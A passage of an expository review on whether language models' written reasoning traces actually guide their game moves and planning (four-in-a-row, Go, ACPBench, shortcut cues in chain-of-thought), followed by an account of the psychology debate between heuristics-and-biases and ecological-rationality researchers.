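O O X
X X .
. O X
```

The model, playing O, wrote that a move to the right of the middle row would make the opponent block in the centre, and that this would force a win. But the centre already held an X, and O had lost whatever it did, because X could complete a line on either of the two empty squares. The paper counts the model's move as optimal, but so was the only other legal move. In another position, the trace gave the number of empty squares as one when there were six, and the move was again optimal. Neither move came from a search through the positions described in the trace.

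### Search trees from four-in-a-row

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested on a much larger scale whether written look-ahead affects the model's move. They used four-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe played on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. A model is less likely to have memorized good moves for this game than for chess or Go, which appear widely online. Psychologists had also measured how people plan in it.

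The tournament had 27 entrants, and every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took part, but their developers release only summaries of their reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the 14 entrants with full traces, which produced 9,696 traces. They include DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and two entries of GPT-OSS-120B with different amounts of reasoning. None of these models is newer than 2025.

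GPT-5 read each trace and extracted a tree of the moves the model had explicitly considered. A node at depth 1 is a move the model might make now, a node at depth 2 is a reply by the opponent, and so on. Suppose a trace considers playing at row 2, column 4, with two possible replies, and also considers row 0, column 3, without going any further. Its tree is:

```
current board
├─ (2,4)
│   ├─ (1,3)
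│   └─ (2,2)
└─ (0,3)
```

To check GPT-5's extraction, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the person's in 75% of cases, and when the two differed, it was typically by a single node. GPT-5 found 158 nodes at depth 3 or beyond, and the person found 164. This comparison matters because missing the deeper moves would have made the models look more short-sighted than they were.

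Models that built bigger search trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also built bigger trees and won more at its higher reasoning setting. This suggests that the extra reasoning helped, though it may also have helped in other ways, such as by making the model read the board more accurately. Most of the trees were shallow. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies (single moves by one player) across the 14 entrants, and 3.48 for the entrant that searched deepest.

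Chen and colleagues then predicted each entrant's win rate from the depth and breadth of its trees, where breadth is the number of first moves considered. Breadth predicted win rate (p = 0.0025), but depth did not significantly improve the prediction once breadth was included (p = 0.82). Because there were 14 data points and depth and breadth were correlated, a modest benefit from depth could easily have gone undetected.

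### How deeply people search

The human figure of 4 to 6 plies comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). People don't write traces, so the researchers fitted a search program to players' moves. The program evaluates positions with a heuristic function, extends the most promising line first, drops poor branches and sometimes leaves out a feature of the board. Planning depth is the length of the line of best play in the tree that the fitted program builds.

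That figure is much higher than 1.78, but the two numbers measure different things. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that their figure is higher than what players themselves report, and that people plan the later moves in a line only loosely. Their program often keeps searching after its decision is settled, and a version that stops earlier gives lower estimates. A language model's tree, by contrast, contains only what the model wrote down. Some of the gap must come from the difference in methods, but nobody has measured how much.

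The human data show that people plan more deeply with practice. Over five sessions, 30 players improved by about 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Chen and colleagues describe human expertise as driven mainly by deeper search, which is a stronger claim than this breakdown supports. Beginners may be more like the language models, since *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) found that people new to a game don't look far ahead.

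### Which parts of the tree predict the move

A tree's depth doesn't show whether the tree guided the move. To find out which parts of the tree mattered, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for choosing a move from it. All four use the same heuristic function *h*, which scores a position by how central each player's pieces are and how many open twos, threes and fours each player has. A line counts as open only if the opponent isn't blocking it.

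The full-tree rule uses minimax, the standard method for two-player games. It applies *h* to the last position in each line and works backwards, assuming that each side makes its best move:

- V(*s*) = *h*(*s*) if the line ends at *s*
- V(*s*) = max V(*s′*) if the language model is to move at *s*
- V(*s*) = min V(*s′*) if the opponent is to move at *s*

Here *s′* stands for the positions that follow *s* in the tree. The myopic rule applies *h* to the position right after each candidate move and ignores everything deeper. The discount rule mixes the two:

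V(*s*) = (1 − γ) *h*(*s*) + γ × (the max or min of V(*s′*))

This is the full-tree rule when γ = 1 and the myopic rule when γ = 0. The no-tree rule does not use the trace and applies *h* to every legal move.

Suppose that in the small tree above, *h* is 2 after (2,4) and 1 after (0,3), but the two replies to (2,4) lead to positions worth −3 and 1.

| Rule | Value of (2,4) | Value of (0,3) | Preferred move |
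|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | −3 | 1 | (0,3) |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | (0,3) |
| Discount, γ = 0.1 | 1.5 | 1 | (2,4) |
| Myopic | 2 | 1 | (2,4) |
| No-tree | 2 | 1 | depends on the other legal moves |

Each rule assigns every candidate a probability proportional to exp V. The researchers set the weights in *h* separately for each rule and each language model, choosing the values that made the model's actual moves most probable. They left out one model, Llama 3.3 70B, because it produced too few usable trees.

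For all 13 remaining entrants, the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule. On turns where only one of the two was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every entrant. The no-tree rule did worse than the rules that used the tree, so the trace contains information about the coming move. Most of that information seems to lie in which moves the model considers at all, especially for models that consider only a few.

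Two checks support the result. Chen and colleagues generated artificial moves from each rule and used their method to identify which rule had produced them. This worked for 12 of the 13 entrants, and the exception had the least data. They also replaced *h* with a more general function that didn't assume which patterns matter. The myopic rule still fit every entrant's moves best, but γ was no longer always near zero. It was 0.21 and 0.44 for the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so these models may have made some use of deeper lines.

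"Myopic" is also a slightly harsh name for this behaviour. The heuristic function counts the opponent's open threes, so a player following the myopic rule can tell from the board, without simulating the reply, that a move would let the opponent win on the next turn. Models that weighted the opponent's threats more heavily relative to their own also won more often. The heuristic is a better shortcut than counting goals in Blocksworld, but it will still miss a trap that takes several moves to appear.

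### Removing parts of the trace

A rule can predict a choice without describing how the model made it, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph as describing the board, analysing a candidate move, announcing the final decision, or making a general comment. It also noted the depth of every move mentioned. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the model that had written it, and made the model answer without further reasoning.

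In every condition, the researchers deleted the paragraphs that announced the decision, because otherwise the model could just repeat it. Deleting only these paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often the move changed when they deleted more.

| Also deleted | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
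| The same, except paragraphs with only depth-1 moves | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, except paragraphs with only depth-1 or only depth-2 moves | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Everything about the largest rejected branch | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The trace affects the move, because deleting the analysis of the chosen move often changes the decision, while deleting a rejected branch almost never does. The model doesn't need to reread its deeper analysis when it answers, because restoring just the paragraphs about the move itself nearly always brings back the original choice.

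The deeper analysis may still have mattered. A paragraph that mentions only the candidate move may contain a verdict, such as "(2,4) looks strong", that the model reached after looking several moves ahead. Restoring that paragraph also restores the result of the look-ahead. The experiment shows that the final answer doesn't depend directly on the deep paragraphs, but they may have shaped the verdict while the model was writing. A direct test would change what the model finds at depth 3 and let it continue reasoning from there.

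The statistical comparison partly fills this gap. If deep lines had regularly changed the models' choices, the full-tree rule should have predicted the moves better than it did. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that these models mostly chose moves for their immediate merits, at least in this game.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons, all of which may be partly true. Attention may be poor at carrying values back through a tree when the relevant positions are scattered over a long text. The models may have learned a different rule, such as responding to the most obvious threat. Ignoring distant positions may be sensible if a model often predicts them wrongly. Whatever the cause, useless analysis carries little penalty, so training may never have removed it.

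### A second game

Results from one game are limited evidence about planning in general. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) extracted search trees from reasoning traces on Go life-and-death problems, in which the player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. They tested newer models, including Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had only summaries of Gemini's reasoning.

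The models did much better when choosing from four given moves than when finding the move themselves. On easy problems, Kimi K2.5 got 52% right with four options and 28% without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80% of easy problems right with four options and 19% of hard problems right without them. Shortening the list of candidate moves therefore removes much of the difficulty, which is consistent with the importance of breadth in four-in-a-row.

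Bai and colleagues also scored how well each model directed its search. Half of the score depends on how small a share of the search tree follows wrong first moves, and half on how early the model considers the right one. Most models scored closer to a search program with no learned guidance than to KataGo, a Go program whose neural network suggests promising moves. Longer traces did not reliably lead to better search.

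A high score is harder to interpret than a low one, because a player who recognises a pattern will look at the right move first, waste little effort on others, and score well with hardly any search. Bai and colleagues didn't edit the traces, so their results don't show whether the deeper lines affected the answer.

### Two planning abilities

Written search also depends on simpler skills. A planner must know which actions are possible, what each one changes, and whether the goal can still be reached afterwards. A mistake in any of these can ruin an otherwise well-organised search. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests such skills separately, with questions about problems from 13 planning domains. The model must produce the answer itself, and a program checks it.

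| Task | What the model must give |
|---|---|
| Applicability | Every action that is possible now |
| Progression | The facts that an action makes true and false |
| Validation | The first impossible action in a faulty plan |
| Justification | A shorter plan with unnecessary actions removed |
| Next action | An action that brings the goal closer |
| Reachability | A fact that can never become true |
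| Action reachability | An action that can never become possible |
| Landmarks | A fact that every plan must make true at some point |

In the Sussman anomaly, "A is clear" is a landmark because no plan can move A without first taking C off it. A block standing on itself is an unreachable fact.

The tasks differ greatly in how much computation they can require. Applicability only requires comparing each action's preconditions with the current state. But reachability and landmarks are PSPACE-hard in general, because the answer may depend on every state that can follow. Scoring is strict, so a model that lists nine of ten possible actions gets no credit. OpenAI's o1-preview (2024) had the best early result on progression, at 89%. It scored 80% on next action and at most 66% on each of the other tasks.

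Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* whether such uneven scores reflect one planning ability or several. They gave the benchmark's 1,040 questions to 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or in a "scratchpad" setting. In the scratchpad setting, they kept files of states to examine, states already visited and dead ends, the same records that a search algorithm with a queue keeps.

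To analyse the answers, Huang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the version that fitted best, a model needs two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question has a difficulty for each of them, b₁ and b₂. The probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

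Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If one of a model's abilities is 2 points above the difficulty and the other is 2 points below it, the terms are 0.88 and 0.12, and the probability of success is about 10%. A formula that added the abilities would give 50%, but that kind of formula fitted the data worse.

Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning. It matters most for applicability, progression and validation, which concern single actions and their immediate results. The second, structural enumeration, matters most for reachability, action reachability and landmarks.

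Only operational reasoning improved with model size and written reasoning. In a regression on the logarithm of model size, the coefficient was 4.34 for operational reasoning and 0.07 for structural enumeration. Compared with direct answers, written reasoning raised the estimate for operational reasoning by 1.81 and lowered the estimate for structural enumeration by 0.39. The scratchpad didn't help with structural enumeration either. For seven of the eight models that could use it properly, overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary written reasoning.

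Bigger models could still do better on structural enumeration questions, despite the flat result for that ability. With written reasoning, accuracy on reachability averaged about 29%, but Qwen3.5 27B got 57%. The statistical analysis divides such gains between the two abilities and attributes nearly all the benefit of size to operational reasoning. The case for two abilities is also less decisive than the coefficients suggest, because using two abilities instead of one raised the accuracy of predictions on held-out answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%.

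In a more direct test, Qwen3.5 27B's accuracy on reachability rose from 57% to 70% when it was given a complete and correct list of what could be reached. A false list that supported a wrong answer lowered accuracy, and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the model was using the content. When it had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly or missed some states. The model was much better at using the results of a search than at carrying one out. But the correct list raised accuracy on action reachability only from 7% to 10%, and it didn't help with landmarks.

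Larger models may well be different. Huang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, the leading commercial models at the time. The strongest models now solve complete planning problems that would be very difficult without some ability to determine what is reachable.

### Cues planted in the trace

In the four-in-a-row experiments, the models seemed to ignore part of what they had written. A trace can also mislead a model that does read it. Yang, Li and colleagues demonstrated this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) by training small transformers of about 10 million parameters from scratch to evaluate arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. The trace divides this task into smaller problems much as a planning trace does, and the researchers could control exactly which shortcuts were available.

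The study compared ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning with a recursive version. In ordinary chain-of-thought, the network writes all its steps into one long trace and can look back at any of them. In the recursive version, it solves each smaller problem in a fresh context and passes back only the answer, so it can't see the steps that led to an earlier result.

The researchers then planted a cue in the training data. In one design, the network computes a number *z*, squares it twice and adds a second number *y*. During training, they always chose *y* so that the final answer was *z*. If *z* is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which becomes 1, and *y* is then 2, which makes the answer 3. The network can get every training problem right by copying *z* from earlier in the trace without doing the addition. In the test, they chose *y* at random. If *z* is 3 and *y* is 5, the correct answer is 6,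 but a network that copies will still answer 3.

Yang and colleagues tried six designs. In all six, the chain-of-thought networks got at least 99.7% right on new problems where the cue still worked, so an ordinary test would have shown no fault. The table gives results for three of the designs after the cue stopped working.

| Planted cue | Chain of thought: correct | Chain of thought: followed the cue | Recursive: correct |
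|---|---|---|---|
| A number worked out early in the trace | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A number inside a step whose result is discarded | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Whether the answer falls at an odd or even position in the trace | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

Across all six, the chain-of-thought networks followed the broken cue in 69.7% to 99.3% of cases. The third design has only two possible answers, so guessing would have given about 50% accuracy. An accuracy of 9.7% means the network consistently applied the wrong rule. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than a fall to chance, which could also happen if the network had no usable method for the new problems.

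Longer problems led to similar failures without a planted cue. Networks trained on traces of up to 595 tokens were nearly perfect within that range. On traces 1.25 to 1.5 times as long, chain-of-thought accuracy fell to 24.5%, while the recursive version stayed at 99.3%.

The chain-of-thought networks failed even though the correct rule was within their capacity. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer that sees the whole trace can imitate the recursive version with only a few extra layers and a constant-factor increase in parameters. They explain the failure by arguing that learning favours the simplest rule that fits the training data, and that a full trace offers more simple rules. Copying *z* is simpler than adding two numbers. The networks that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained on star graphs learned to copy for much the same reason.

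Hiding the rest of the trace removes only the shortcuts that depend on it. In some preliminary designs, the number passed back still revealed the cue, so the recursive networks could learn the same shortcut. The planted cues were also always right during training, so training did not push the networks to learn anything else. Cues in ordinary text are right only some of the time, and these experiments do not show how often a cue must fail before a network stops relying on it.

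## The dispute over human heuristics

Both sides of a decades-old dispute in psychology accept that people often judge by simple rules, using cues that are right only some of the time. They call these rules heuristics, meaning rules of thumb rather than a planner's estimates of the distance to the goal. They disagree about whether heuristics are mainly a source of error or a sensible way to deal with an uncertain world, and about which experiments could settle the matter.

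### Judging by resemblance

Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), proposed that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one about probability. They compared this to judging distance partly by how sharply an object appears. The rule usually works, because distant objects look more blurred, but it makes things seem too far away in poor visibility and too near on a clear day. The heuristics and biases research programme uses errors that always go the same way as evidence of the rules that produce them.

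The article described three heuristics. People who use representativeness judge how likely something is to belong to a group by how much it resembles a typical member. People who use availability judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who use anchoring start from some number and adjust it too little. In one demonstration of anchoring, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

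The best-known test of representativeness used short descriptions of people, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants learned that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others learned the reverse. They then judged how likely each description was to belong to an engineer. Bayes' rule gives the correct odds:

odds of engineer = (number of engineers / number of lawyers) × L

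Here L is how many times more likely the description is for an engineer than for a lawyer. L is the same for both groups of participants, so the odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, times as high in the first group as in the second. If L is 2, for example, the correct probabilities are 82% and 46%.

The two groups gave essentially the same answers. They knew how to use the proportions, since they correctly answered 70% and 30% when they had no description. But when the description of a man called Dick gave no clue to his profession, both groups put the probability that he was an engineer at 50%. Dick resembles an engineer as much as a lawyer, and a judgment based on resemblance does not take the proportions into account.

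### Minds and environments

The economist Herbert Simon had opened up the subject before Tversky and Kahneman worked on it. He argued that people can't list every option, work out the consequences of each and choose the best, so they "satisfice", taking the first option that is good enough. But he also argued in 1956 that the environments people live in have properties that make simpler methods of choice possible. He later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the abilities of the person.

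Kahneman, quoted in *Ecological rationality and economics* (Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, 2023), described his work with Tversky as an attempt to map bounded rationality by studying how people's beliefs and choices depart from the optimal ones. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) objected that this approach measured people against the laws of probability and left out the environments in which they use their heuristics. The alternative, ecological rationality, is the view that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the structure of an environment. To support it, they needed a heuristic precise enough to run on a computer and an environment in which to test it.

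### Take-the-best

They chose a simple question: which of two German cities has more inhabitants? Their heuristic, take-the-best, answers it in five steps.

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess. If you recognise both, continue.
2. Recall what you know about both cities on the best cue you haven't yet tried.
3. Check whether the cue separates them, meaning that one city has the feature and the other doesn't, or you don't know whether it does.
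4. If it separates them, stop searching. Otherwise go back to step 2.
5. Choose the city that has the feature. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

The best cue is the one with the highest validity. A cue's validity is the share of pairs in which the city with the feature is larger, counting only pairs in which just one city has the feature. Gigerenzer and Goldstein used nine cues and all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which form 3,403 pairs. The table shows five of the cues.

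| Cue | Validity | Share of pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Has hosted an exposition | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Football team in the top league | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| On the intercity rail line | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Has a university | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The capital cue is always right but rarely applies, because only 82 of the 3,403 pairs include the capital. Across the nine cues, those with higher validity tended to separate fewer pairs.

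Because of the first step, knowing less can be an advantage. In a pilot study with 26 students in Chicago, the German cities they recognised were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons. Suppose someone recognises half the cities and knows nothing else about them. In about half of all pairs they recognise exactly one city, and they get 80% of these right. They guess on the other pairs and get 50% right, which makes 65% overall. Someone who recognises every city but knows nothing else has to guess every time and gets 50%.

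Gigerenzer and Goldstein then simulated people who recognised different numbers of cities and knew different amounts about them. Take-the-best chose correctly in 65.8% of pairs, averaged over all these states of knowledge. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for combining cues into a weighted sum, got 65.7%. Tallying, which counts the features each city has, got 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information out of 20.

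Regression had set its weights using the cities' actual populations, so this comparison did not test prediction. A later one by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein did, as Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recount in *Homo Heuristicus*. It used 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from one half of a data set and then predicted the other half. Regression was the most accurate on the half it had learned from but the least accurate on the new half. Averaged over the 20 data sets, take-the-best predicted best and tallying came second. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for each of its rivals. Gigerenzer's group had asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, and they consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage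 points worse than regression.

### When one cue is enough

Take-the-best chooses by the strongest cue that distinguishes the options and ignores weaker ones, so it should fail when several weaker cues together matter more. Suppose an option's true value is a weighted sum of three yes-or-no cues, of which the first is the strongest. If option A has only the first cue and option B has only the second and third, take-the-best chooses A even when the second and third weights add up to more than the first.

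| Weights of the three cues | Value of A | Value of B | Better option | Take-the-best chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | A | A |
| 3, 2, 2 | 3 | 4 | B | A |

With weights of 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best agrees with the weighted sum on every possible pair. The first weight is larger than the other two combined, and the second is larger than the third, so later cues can never reverse a choice based on an earlier one. Weights like these are called noncompensatory. Gigerenzer and Brighton also allow a weight to equal the sum of those after it, as in 3, 2, 1. In that case A and B have the same value, so choosing A is not a mistake.

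With weights of 3, 2 and 2, take-the-best chooses the worse option in only one pair. Three yes-or-no cues can form eight combinations, which make 28 pairs. In the other 27 pairs, take-the-best never chooses the worse option, provided the weights are positive and no cue weighs more than the one before it. In each of these pairs, the option it chooses has at least as many of the first one, two and three cues as the other, so no set of weights in that order can make it worse. Researchers call this cumulative dominance. The exception is the pair in which option A has only the first cue and the other option has only the second and third. Option A leads by one cue to none after the first, is level after the second, and is behind by one to two after the third.

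The accuracy lost by using take-the-best therefore depends on how often an option with only the best cue is compared with an option that has all the others. If the cues are strongly correlated, such pairs are rare, because an option with the best cue usually has the others too. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos cite a study by Özgür Şimşek, which found that noncompensatory weights and the two kinds of dominance were very common in 51 real data sets. In the median data set, a heuristic of this kind did as well as a linear regression in about 90% of cases.

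### Why ignoring information can improve predictions

If take-the-best agrees with a weighted sum, it will do as well as the weighted sum. To do better than regression, it needs some further advantage. Gigerenzer and Brighton find one in a standard result from statistics:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

"Bias" here means the difference between the truth and the average prediction a method would make if it learned from many different samples. In heuristics-and-biases research, it means a departure from the laws of probability. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the unpredictable part of the outcome, which no method can remove.

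Suppose the true value is 20. A flexible method gives predictions that average 20 but vary between samples with a variance of 9. A crude method predicts 22 whatever the sample, so it has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. The crude method's predictions are always too high, but its expected squared error is only 4 plus noise, compared with 9 plus noise for the flexible method.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted increasingly flexible curves (polynomials of higher degree) to random samples of 30 observations. More flexible curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple curve, of degree 4, best predicted the other observations, and predictions got worse at higher degrees. In an artificial version, the true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree-10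 curve could match the true pattern, because the degree-10 curve had fitted the noise in its sample.

Take-the-best reduces variance by ignoring how the cues depend on each other. A more thorough version uses as its second cue the one that works best on the pairs the first cue left undecided, and so on down the list. This accounts for dependencies, but each choice relies on fewer observations than the last, so the cue order varies more from sample to sample. On the German cities, this version predicted worse than ordinary take-the-best and about as well as several complex machine-learning methods.

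Ignoring dependencies between cues can also make predictions worse, as it did in an artificial environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton built. The cues there were uncorrelated and had a noncompensatory pattern, which ought to suit take-the-best. Take-the-best had no bias, but the more thorough version predicted better because its variance was lower. With noncompensatory weights, the right order of cues will always give the right answers, but a particular method may not learn that order well from a small sample.

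The argument also implies that simple rules should lose their advantage with more data, which reduces variance. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, in *Fast, frugal, and rational* (2003), seemed to find this when they compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods on the German cities. Take-the-best matched or beat them when it learned from up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind when it learned from more. But Henry Brighton later pointed out that the test cities included the ones used for learning, which favours methods that fit their training data closely. When Brighton tested the methods only on cities they had not learned from, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size. However, the data set has only 83 cities, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen with thousands of examples.

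The same trade-off appears in investment. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a study that compared 14 sophisticated methods for choosing a portfolio with the rule of dividing money equally among the available funds. The sophisticated methods learned from ten years of stock data. The simple rule used none, but ranked first of the 15 on one measure of performance, second on another and fifth on a third.

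All these tests measure how accurate a heuristic is in an environment, not whether people use it. The evidence on use is more disputed. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite experiments in which most participants followed take-the-best, and argue that other researchers set unreasonably strict standards for it. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) replies that Gigerenzer and Brighton's arguments and reanalyses have conceptual and methodological faults.

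### The 1996 exchange

In 1996, the year take-the-best appeared, the two sides argued directly in *Psychological Review*. Gigerenzer (1991) had credited the heuristics and biases programme with making judgment under uncertainty a central topic of psychology, but attacked its norms and explanations. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) answered this and later criticisms in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, and Gigerenzer (1996) replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*.

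Much of the argument about norms concerned a fictional woman named Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Many people judge it more probable that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This judgment seems to violate the rules of probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer objected that frequentist statisticians define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases. On that definition, a single case such as Linda has no probability, so a judgment about her can't violate those rules.

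Kahneman and Tversky called this position "normative agnosticism" and thought it far too permissive. They pointed out that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people would call it a mistake to deny this, even though it concerns a single case. In their experiments, most people preferred a bet on Linda being a feminist bank teller to a bet on her being a bank teller, though the second bet wins whenever the first does. They added that only two of the twelve biases in the 1974 article involved probabilities of single events. One of the others involved estimating the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, which is a matter of fact.

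Kahneman and Tversky have the better case on the Linda problem, because the conjunction rule it illustrates is a matter of logic and needs no theory of probability. But *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* finds that Gigerenzer's main point was much less extreme than agnosticism about norms for single cases. On this reading, he accepted that such norms can exist but objected that researchers took them for granted. Gigerenzer (2001) argues more specifically that a probability depends on the group of cases to which someone compares the event. People may have different groups in mind, so an experimenter has to find out which one they are using before marking their answer wrong.

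The two sides also disagreed about the effect of asking for frequencies. Gigerenzer had argued that several well-known errors disappear if people estimate how many cases out of a hundred fit a description. Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had discovered this effect themselves. In an earlier study, they had asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of people gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because it is part of the first. When the researchers instead asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made the error, and reversing the order of the questions reduced this to 11%.

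They explained the improvement differently, however. They argued that asking for numbers helps people notice that one group is part of the other, but only if people consider both groups together. To test this, they asked people about 1,000 women who fitted Linda's description. Among people who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers, 64% gave consistent answers. But when separate groups of people each estimated only one of the numbers, the median answers were "13–20" bank tellers and "more than 50" feminist bank tellers. So people can still make the error when asked about frequencies if nothing draws their attention to the overlap.

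Gigerenzer replied that he had proposed models that predict when judgments of frequency will and won't be accurate, and that he had never simply claimed that frequencies make all illusions disappear.

### Which questions belong in a test

Researchers also disagreed about the choice of test questions. When people are 90% confident in their answers to general knowledge questions, they may be right only about 75% of the time. Gigerenzer argued that this overconfidence came from the questions, because researchers tend to select difficult or even misleading ones. If cities with football teams are usually larger, a person can know how reliable that cue is and still do badly on a quiz full of exceptions. On his account, overconfidence should disappear when questions are drawn at random from a natural set, such as all pairs of large German cities.

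Kahneman and Tversky agreed that selecting hard questions can produce spurious overconfidence, but denied that this explains all overconfidence. Some studies with randomly drawn pairs found no overconfidence, while others with slightly harder questions found a good deal. Overconfidence also appears in recession forecasts and medical diagnoses, where nobody has selected the cases to be misleading. They also doubted that anyone could define a random sample of questions about politics or baseball.

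Gigerenzer and Brighton give a clearer example of a selective test. In a 1973 study of availability, Tversky and Kahneman asked whether each of the consonants K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people chose the first position for most of the letters, supposedly because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. All five are more common in the third position, but most consonants are more common in the first, so a person who always chose the first position would be right about most consonants despite being wrong about all five tested.

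The misleading sample was still useful, because if the researchers had tested only letters that are more common in first position, people who relied on availability and people who knew the true frequencies would have given the same answers. Testing the five letters could separate these explanations, but not measure how often people misjudge letter frequencies in general.

Ortmann and Spiliopoulos report that in earlier research, which was more favorable to human judgment, people often learned probabilities from experience, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's experiments mostly described them in words. But learning from experience does not prevent every error. Kahneman and Tversky cite an experiment in which people diagnosed 250 patients with one of two diseases and learned the correct answer each time. One disease was three times as common as the other, but when people later estimated how often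 each symptom indicated the rarer disease, they answered as if the two were equally common.

People seem to give the proportions of engineers and lawyers somewhat more weight when they draw the descriptions at random themselves. Gigerenzer had claimed that they then stop neglecting the proportions. In his own experiment the proportions did have more effect, but judgments on all six informative descriptions still differed from Bayes' rule by 6.6% to 15.5%, in the direction that representativeness predicts. Kahneman and Tversky conclude that people generally give such proportions too little weight but don't ignore them. The 1974 article made the stronger claim that people effectively ignore them once they have a description.

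### Whether the heuristics can be tested

Gigerenzer's other main complaint was that representativeness and availability are too vague to test. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with two opposite beliefs. After a run of reds at roulette, many people expect black, but after a basketball player has scored several times in a row, many expect another score. Researchers have attributed both beliefs to representativeness, so it doesn't predict whether people will expect a streak to end or continue.

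Kahneman and Tversky answered that representativeness needs no definition in advance because researchers can measure it. In one type of experiment, some people rank professions by how closely a described person resembles the typical member of each, while others rank the same professions by how likely the person is to belong to each. The two rankings are almost identical, and neither depends on a psychologist's theory of resemblance.

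This is a good answer for experiments that measured resemblance separately, but not for those where researchers applied the label after seeing the result, as with roulette and basketball. Availability did worse in a later test by Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, which Gigerenzer and Brighton describe. The researchers in that test measured availability by how many words people could produce for a letter and, separately, by how quickly the first one came to mind. Neither measure predicted people's estimates of letter frequency, and the two hardly agreed with each other. The estimates followed the true frequencies fairly well, except that people overestimated rare cases and underestimated common ones.

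### Choosing a heuristic and explaining its failures

Ecological rationality also has difficulties. If the mind has many heuristics and each works only in some environments, it needs a way to select the right one. If selecting it required a full analysis of the environment, the heuristic would no longer save work.

Gigerenzer and Brighton suggest three ways people could choose a heuristic without such an analysis. Memory rules out some heuristics, since someone who has heard of both tennis players in a match can't pick the winner by recognising only one. Feedback strengthens heuristics that have worked. People also seem to respond to the structure of the environment. Recognising a Swiss city is a good sign that it is large but is almost no help in judging how far it is from the centre of Switzerland. In an experiment by Rüdiger Pohl, 89% of participants relied on recognition to judge population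 and 54% to judge distance. The difference is evidence that people select heuristics to suit the task, but many still used recognition where it was little help. Gigerenzer and Brighton acknowledge that researchers are far from fully understanding how people make this selection.

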